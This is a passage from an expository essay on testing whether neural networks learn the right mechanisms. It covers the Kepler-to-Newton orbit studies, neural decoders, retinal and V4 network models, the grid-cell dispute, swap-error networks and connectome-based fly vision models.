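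Another kind of copy put all its attention on the bracket with the highest score. It matched the original on new arrangements too, but on sequences nested more than 10 deep it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. A researcher would underestimate how well the network generalises by relying on the first copy and overestimate it by relying on the second.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplifying one component of attention had its worst effects when the next character belonged to a name used earlier in the program. For these characters, the simplified copy matched the original's prediction in 75% of cases for Java, but in as few as 61% for languages outside the training data. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to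 the correct bracket.

The dimensions that vary most across familiar inputs aren't always the ones a network needs for unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who interprets a few principal components can check this by building a copy of the network that keeps only those components and comparing it with the original on new inputs.

### From orbits to forces

A network can also predict well on new inputs without having learned the laws that produced them. Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, but his description could not be applied to other problems. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether what a transformer learns when trained to predict orbits is more like Kepler's description or Newton's laws.

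Researchers trained a network on simulated positions of planets orbiting a sun, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance from the sun reduces the force to a quarter. A network that already used this law should need few examples to apply it everywhere.

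The predicted forces were poor. The formula the researchers found to describe them made no physical sense, and it changed with the set of solar systems they used. Part of the task may have been unfair, because the force on a small planet is proportional to its mass, which hardly affects its orbit. That alone would not obviously explain why the formula kept changing.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test. They adapt a network many times to small invented tasks in which the right output depends only on the state of a proposed model. They then measure, on other inputs, how often the network gives the same output to two inputs with the same state and how often it gives different outputs to two inputs with different states. Both measures are necessary because a network that always gave the same output would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

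In a bandit task, the state could be a set of Q-values. Different reward histories can produce the same Q-values, as an earlier example showed. A network that retains only Q-values should respond the same way to such histories in every invented task, whatever the outputs mean. If it often responds differently, it retains information that the Q-values don't contain.

Networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the whole board. This is enough to predict a legal move but not to perform other tasks that depend on the board. Networks that did better on the test also adapted better to such tasks.

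More training data may not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens, and looks for the cause in the inductive biases of transformers, meaning the kinds of solution they tend to learn.

### What transfer can distinguish

With constructed inputs, like the made-up bandit histories described earlier, researchers can compare two mappings across a wider range of inputs than held-out data covers. Adapting a network to a new task can also reveal something about its state, because the new task may need information that made no difference to the old one.

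No constructed input can separate Q-learning from the model that stores every reward, but a new task can. Suppose the task is to report the reward before last. The model that stores every reward needs only a new output rule, whereas the Q-learner has merged that reward into an estimate and can't recover it. For this comparison to work, the researcher must retrain only the output, because if all the parameters can change, the network could learn to store rewards during the new training.

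Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the orbit network might contain information about forces that fine-tuning on a few examples didn't use. A swap could test this if the researcher had a good guess about where in the network that information would be.

Successful transfer doesn't identify a mechanism either. The Clock and Pizza networks both answered every held-out sum correctly, and telling them apart required measuring their scores and changing their internal circles.

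## Networks and simpler models of neural recordings

Researchers who fit models to choices see only the final output of the process that produced those choices. Recordings from a brain can also include intermediate steps, so researchers can compare a network's internal states with the activity of neurons. They can then reject a network that has the right mapping but the wrong mechanism. This comparison works only if the network's units are meant to correspond to something in the brain, and in some of the most accurate models they aren't.

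### Reading movements from the motor cortex

A brain–machine interface records neurons in the motor cortex and uses a program called a decoder to turn their activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a decoder called the population vector, which Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner published in 1986. It gives each neuron a preferred direction, the direction of movement for which the neuron fires most. Each neuron then votes for its preferred direction, with a weight equal to its firing rate:

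P = Σᵢ rᵢ dᵢ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, dᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in that neuron's preferred direction, and P is the predicted movement.

Suppose one neuron prefers down and fires 40 times a second, and another prefers left and fires 10 times a second. The sum is an arrow 40 units down and 10 to the left, about 14 degrees left of straight down. If the second neuron fires faster, the arrow points further left. If both rates double, the direction stays the same. Chirimuuta uses the decoder as an example of an intelligible model because people can work this out without running it.

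She also points out that it falsely assumes that a typical neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve as the intended direction moves away from the preferred one, and that preferred directions are spread evenly. If the electrodes picked up two neurons that prefer left, each firing 10 times a second, the same intended movement would come out 27 degrees left of down. Such errors matter less when someone controls a cursor in real time, probably because they can see and correct them.

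A later decoder, the Kalman filter, combines the latest neural activity with a prediction from the movement so far. If the cursor has been moving right at 10 centimetres a second and the latest activity indicates 20, a filter that gives both equal weight moves it at 15. This smooths out noise, but the filter still relies on movement being proportional to neural activity.

Sussillo and co-authors dropped that assumption in 2012 by training a recurrent network to associate neural activity with intended movements. Chirimuuta reports that users reached targets faster with the network than with a Kalman filter. In later work the network was also faster and more accurate than an improved filter, and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. These comparisons don't measure how much the network improves on the population vector, the easiest decoder to understand.

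The network has no preferred directions to inspect. A researcher could raise one neuron's firing rate in the input and see where the cursor goes, but the result might depend on how all the other neurons were firing. The network's units don't represent neurons, so a researcher who explained them might learn little about how the motor cortex works.

### A network of the retina

The retina is a better place to test a network's mechanism because physiologists already know a lot about its cells. Light-sensitive cells send signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. ON cells respond when the light gets brighter and OFF cells when it gets dimmer.

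The standard simple model of a retinal ganglion cell is the linear–nonlinear model. It takes a weighted sum of the brightness at each point over the last fraction of a second and passes the result through a fixed curve. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) compared this model with convolutional networks, using recordings from salamanders. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small patch of the image, and copies of the same unit cover the whole image. A set of copies resembles a cell type, which also consists of many similar cells spread across the retina.

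The network had about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 4,000 for the simpler models, yet it was less prone to overfitting. After training on 25 minutes of recordings, it predicted held-out responses better than a linear–nonlinear model fitted to 60 minutes. McIntosh and colleagues expect that the convolutional design limits overfitting. All copies of a filter share the same weights, so the network can't learn a special rule for one corner of the image. It also predicted better than the simpler models when trained on white noise (a random flickering pattern) and tested on natural scenes.

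Adding layers helped only up to three. A later review, *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), also reports that at least three layers seem necessary for natural scenes.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, used a similar network with eight cell types in each of its first two layers and the ganglion cells in the third. They trained it on responses to natural images jittered to mimic small eye movements. It predicted new responses substantially better than the linear–nonlinear model, and better than a version of that model that also uses a cell's recent spikes. Its accuracy came close to the noise ceiling, but they estimated the ceiling from only 5 to 10 repeats of each test stimulus and say that more repeats would raise the estimate.

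### Checking the network against real cells

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained the network only on ganglion cells, so they could test it on the bipolar and amacrine cells that lie between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. They had recordings of 43 such cells from other retinas, responding to a flickering checkerboard. They gave the network the same checkerboard as input and looked for the unit whose activity best matched each cell's.

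The best-matching units resembled the recorded cells about as closely as the most similar recorded cells resembled each other. Searching 16 types of unit at many locations would produce some high correlations by chance, but chance matches shouldn't recur across networks. When the researchers retrained the network from different random starting weights, it developed similar units. The units that best matched real cells also tended to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas.

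The match is approximate. Most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, so the test provides less evidence about ON cells. A unit in the network can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which most real retinal cells can't do. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, where the researchers might have expected only bipolar cells. The researchers don't claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell.

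They also tested the network on simple artificial stimuli that had revealed surprising effects in real retinas. Although it was trained only on natural scenes, the network reproduced nearly all of these effects. At first it failed to distinguish an object moving against a background from movement of the whole image, but it succeeded after training on films of swimming fish. Networks trained on white noise reproduced several of the effects poorly or not at all. Reproducing the effects after training on natural scenes is stronger evidence than accuracy on held-out natural scenes would have been, because the artificial stimuli differ so much from the training data.

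### Reducing the network to small circuits

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, developed a way to find out which units produce these effects. They split the ganglion cell's response into contributions from the units in the first layer:

contribution of a unit = its activity × its average effect on the response

They calculate a unit's average effect by fading the stimulus in from a blank grey screen and measuring, at each step, how much a small change in the unit's activity would change the response. They average because a unit's effect can change as the stimulus gets stronger.

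Suppose a ganglion cell adds the activity of an excitatory unit, subtracts that of an inhibitory unit, and responds with whatever exceeds a threshold of 4. At full strength, the stimulus drives the excitatory unit to 10 and the inhibitory unit to 2, so the response is 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. During the first half of the fade-in, the total stays below the threshold, so neither unit affects the response. During the second half, their effects are 1 and −1. The average effects are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, which give contributions of 5 and −1 that add up to the response of 4. Using the effects at full strength would have given 10 and −2, which add up to twice the response.

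The network's first layer has 8 cell types with 36 × 36 copies of each, or 10,368 units. When the whole screen flashes, all copies of a type receive the same input, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up their contributions and reduce the number to 8. For a moving bar, which looks the same along its length, they reduced it to 8 × 36 = 288. They then kept only the types with large contributions and built a small circuit from them. They did this for four effects:

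| Stimulus | What ganglion cells do | What the small circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden dimming | Respond earlier when the change is larger | OFF cells excite quickly, and ON cells then cut the response short, more strongly for larger changes |
| Steadily moving bar | Shift their peak activity forward along the bar's path, making up for delays | Inhibition cuts off the activity trailing behind the bar |
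| Bar that reverses | Fire together at a fixed delay after the reversal | Inhibition cuts off late excitation, more strongly for reversals further away |
| Regular flashes that stop | Fire a large burst when the next response was due | One OFF and two ON cell types respond with different timing |

The explanations for the moving bar and the reversing bar broadly agree with earlier models that physiologists built from experiments, but the explanation for the missing flash is new. The burst after a missing flash comes later when the flashes were slow than when they were fast. One earlier model explained this with bipolar cells that adapt to the rhythm, but recordings suggest that they don't. In another model, the rhythm changed when the burst starts but not when it peaks.

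In the circuit that Tanaka and colleagues found, one ON cell type sums its input over several flashes, so it responds more when they come close together. A second ON type responds only to the last flash, and its response comes later. The burst peaks early after fast flashes because the first type contributes strongly, but that contribution shrinks as the flashes slow, leaving mainly the later response of the second type. The timing of the burst can therefore change with the flash rate without the circuit having to store the rhythm.

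This directly challenges Chirimuuta's claim that networks like McIntosh and colleagues' don't suggest a diagram of the neural circuit, because the network did suggest one for each of these four stimuli. But each small circuit explains only one very simple stimulus. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that in natural scenes, different combinations of cell types produce different bursts of activity. Nobody has reduced the network's responses to natural scenes to one small circuit. Chirimuuta's argument was mainly about natural conditions, so a weaker form of it still holds.

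### Two circuits for the same effect

The small circuits also depend on how researchers do the reduction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method again and got different circuits for two of the four effects. For the missing flash, they found two OFF cell types and one ON type, where Tanaka and colleagues had found one OFF and two ON. Both circuits reproduce the shift in the burst's timing. Drug experiments suggest that the real retina needs ON bipolar cells for this effect, but both circuits contain them. To choose between the circuits, physiologists would have to silence or record from the specific cell types each requires.

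In Tanaka and colleagues' circuit, inhibition from ON cells makes the response to sudden dimming earlier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the ON and OFF pathways both carry excitation and inhibition, and that either pathway can make the response earlier. An older experiment favours the second account, because the OFF pathway still responded earlier to larger changes after a drug had blocked the ON pathway.

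The earlier analysis may have missed inhibition in the OFF pathway because it added up the contributions from each cell type, which lets excitation and inhibition cancel. The later analysis separated excitation from inhibition first. Neither set of circuits is wrong as a summary of the network, but a physiologist who read only the first paper would have looked for the inhibition in the wrong place, or in only one of two places.

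### Compressing a model of visual cortex

Researchers lack such detailed knowledge of the cells in the visual cortex. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) made their networks smaller instead. They recorded neurons in V4, a macaque region that responds to fairly complex shapes, and first trained a large group of networks to predict the responses together. This ensemble was about 50% more accurate than the networks neuroscientists usually take from image recognition.

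They then compressed the ensemble into compact models with about 5,000 times fewer parameters and roughly the same accuracy. So once the ensemble was trained, nearly all of its parameters were unnecessary for predicting these neurons. The extra parameters may still have helped it reach a good solution during training, as large teacher networks did when Ji-An and colleagues used them to train tiny networks on choices.

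The researchers tested the compact models by using them to design images that should make a particular neuron respond very strongly, then showing those images to the animals. The real neurons' preferences matched the models'. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes a similar search for the moving, coloured stimuli that most excite mouse ganglion cells. Such searches help establish what a neuron responds to, even if nobody knows how the network computes that response.

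Cowley and colleagues looked inside the compact models and found that they shared similar filters in their early stages and differed mainly in how they combined the filters' outputs. For a neuron that detects dots, they could trace the computation through a few simple steps. Many of the other compact models will probably be harder to explain. A network with 50 million parameters still has 10,000 after shrinking 5,000-fold, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that anyone can summarise them.

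### Grid cells and the choice of training targets

The retina and V4 models learned from neural recordings. Other networks learn only to perform a task, and researchers then look for units that resemble neurons. Finding such units does not by itself show that the brain has these neurons because it performs the same task.

Grid cells are a well-known case. Each one fires when an animal reaches any of many locations that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups had trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements, and reported units with similar patterns.

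Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained many such networks with different settings. Most learned to keep track of position, but grid patterns appeared only with particular settings. The most important setting was the output the network was trained to produce. Networks generally did not develop grids when they output position as coordinates, or through simulated place cells with a simple bump of activity around one location. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell's activity had a peak surrounded by a dip, and the width the researchers chose for this profile largely determined the grid's spacing.

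They concluded that the grids came from choices built into the training, not from path integration alone. Researchers who already knew what grid cells look like could have kept adjusting the targets until grids appeared.

Some of the researchers they criticised replied the same year. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argued that their published theory had already specified the conditions under which grids appear, including targets with the right profile and a rule that units can't have negative activity. On their account, a network without grids under other conditions confirms the theory.

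The reply defends the mathematics well, but it concedes that the targets matter, which the critics needed for their main point. The theory that path integration with these targets produces grids explains grid cells in animals only if something in the brain serves as those targets. The critics argue that real place cells don't have the required profile. Researchers can settle that with recordings of place cells, but not by training more networks.

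### Training networks to make mistakes

A network trained to perform a task perfectly may also differ from the brain because brains make mistakes. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, trained networks to reproduce a mistake in visual memory. In their task, a person or monkey sees two coloured items, waits, gets a cue that picks out one of them, waits again, and reports its colour. Sometimes they report the other item's colour, which is called a swap error.

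Ordinary training methods can't easily reproduce swaps. Suppose the colours are points on a circle, with the cued colour at 0 degrees and the other at 90, and people swap on 10% of trials. A network that minimises squared error does best by giving the average of the responses, which points to about 6 degrees. It would be slightly wrong on every trial, while people are nearly right on most and completely wrong on a few. Radmard and colleagues adapted a method from image generators, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. On each trial the network's output settles near one colour or the other, and training adjusts how often it settles on each.

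Training the networks takes more data than experiments provide, so they were trained on artificial responses from a simpler statistical model of swap errors. That model was set by hand to reflect typical findings, not fitted to a real dataset. The networks therefore learned a simplified version of the errors that people and animals make.

They compared the networks with earlier recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques, which made swap errors on roughly 10% of trials. If each neuron's firing rate is treated as one dimension, the average activity for different colours forms a ring in a plane, with separate planes for the upper and lower items. The two planes were at right angles before the cue. During the cue they turned until they were nearly parallel, and they stayed that way until the monkey responded. The monkeys' brains apparently kept the two colours apart until one was needed,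 then put that colour in the same format whether it came from the upper or lower item.

This sharp turn also appeared in networks that made swap errors about as often as the monkeys did. Networks trained to give the right answer did not fully reproduce it. Neither did networks trained by the new method without swaps, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference. None of the networks had received neural data, which makes the agreement more convincing.

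A second set of networks had to use an item's location as the cue. Their planes turned in the expected way only if training had made swaps more common for items that were close together, as they are in people. When swaps were equally common at all distances, the alignment hardly changed over time. Radmard and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a flat line to the alignment. Compared with the flat line, the S-shaped curve reduced the mean squared error by 0.065 for the networks with realistic swaps, 0.013 for those without swaps and 0.004 for those trained to be correct. This comparison measures only whether the alignment changes in an S-shaped way, so planes that turned apart could also score well. The monkeys always saw the items in the same two places, so these results are more predictions about a richer task than a comparison with the recordings.

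Radmard and colleagues don't know why making errors should bring a network closer to the brain. They also gave each unit a branching structure, modelled on real neurons, after finding it hard to get two distinct responses from standard designs. Given the grid-cell dispute, it would be worth checking whether the result depends on this choice. Physiologists can test their prediction that swap errors should be more common on trials where the two planes are already closer to parallel before the cue.

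### Starting from the wiring

In all these networks except the decoder, researchers had to work out afterwards which units or patterns corresponded to which neurons. Building the network from a map of the real connections avoids this problem. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from the fruit fly's connectome, a wiring diagram traced from electron-microscope images. The network covers 64 cell types in the parts of the visual system that process motion. Each unit stands for a particular neuron, and units are connected only where the real neurons are.

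The wiring diagram leaves out some things a simulation needs, such as how quickly each cell responds and how strong each kind of connection is. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that cells of the same type share these properties, which left 734 free parameters for a network of tens of thousands of neurons. They set these parameters by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using recordings of neural activity.

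The network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the units that represent T4 and T5 cells responded to motion in particular directions, as the real cells do. The researchers knew in advance which units represented these cells, so they couldn't improve the match by searching for the units that responded most like them. This makes the comparison a stricter test than the search for matching units in the retina network.

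Networks with the same wiring but different starting values sometimes learned to solve the task in different ways, though those that detected motion best also tended to match the recordings more closely. In simulations with artificial networks, Lappalainen and colleagues found that knowing the connections helps most when each neuron connects to only a few others. When nearly every neuron connects to every other, a wiring diagram rules out very few solutions, and researchers still need recordings to find out what the cells do.
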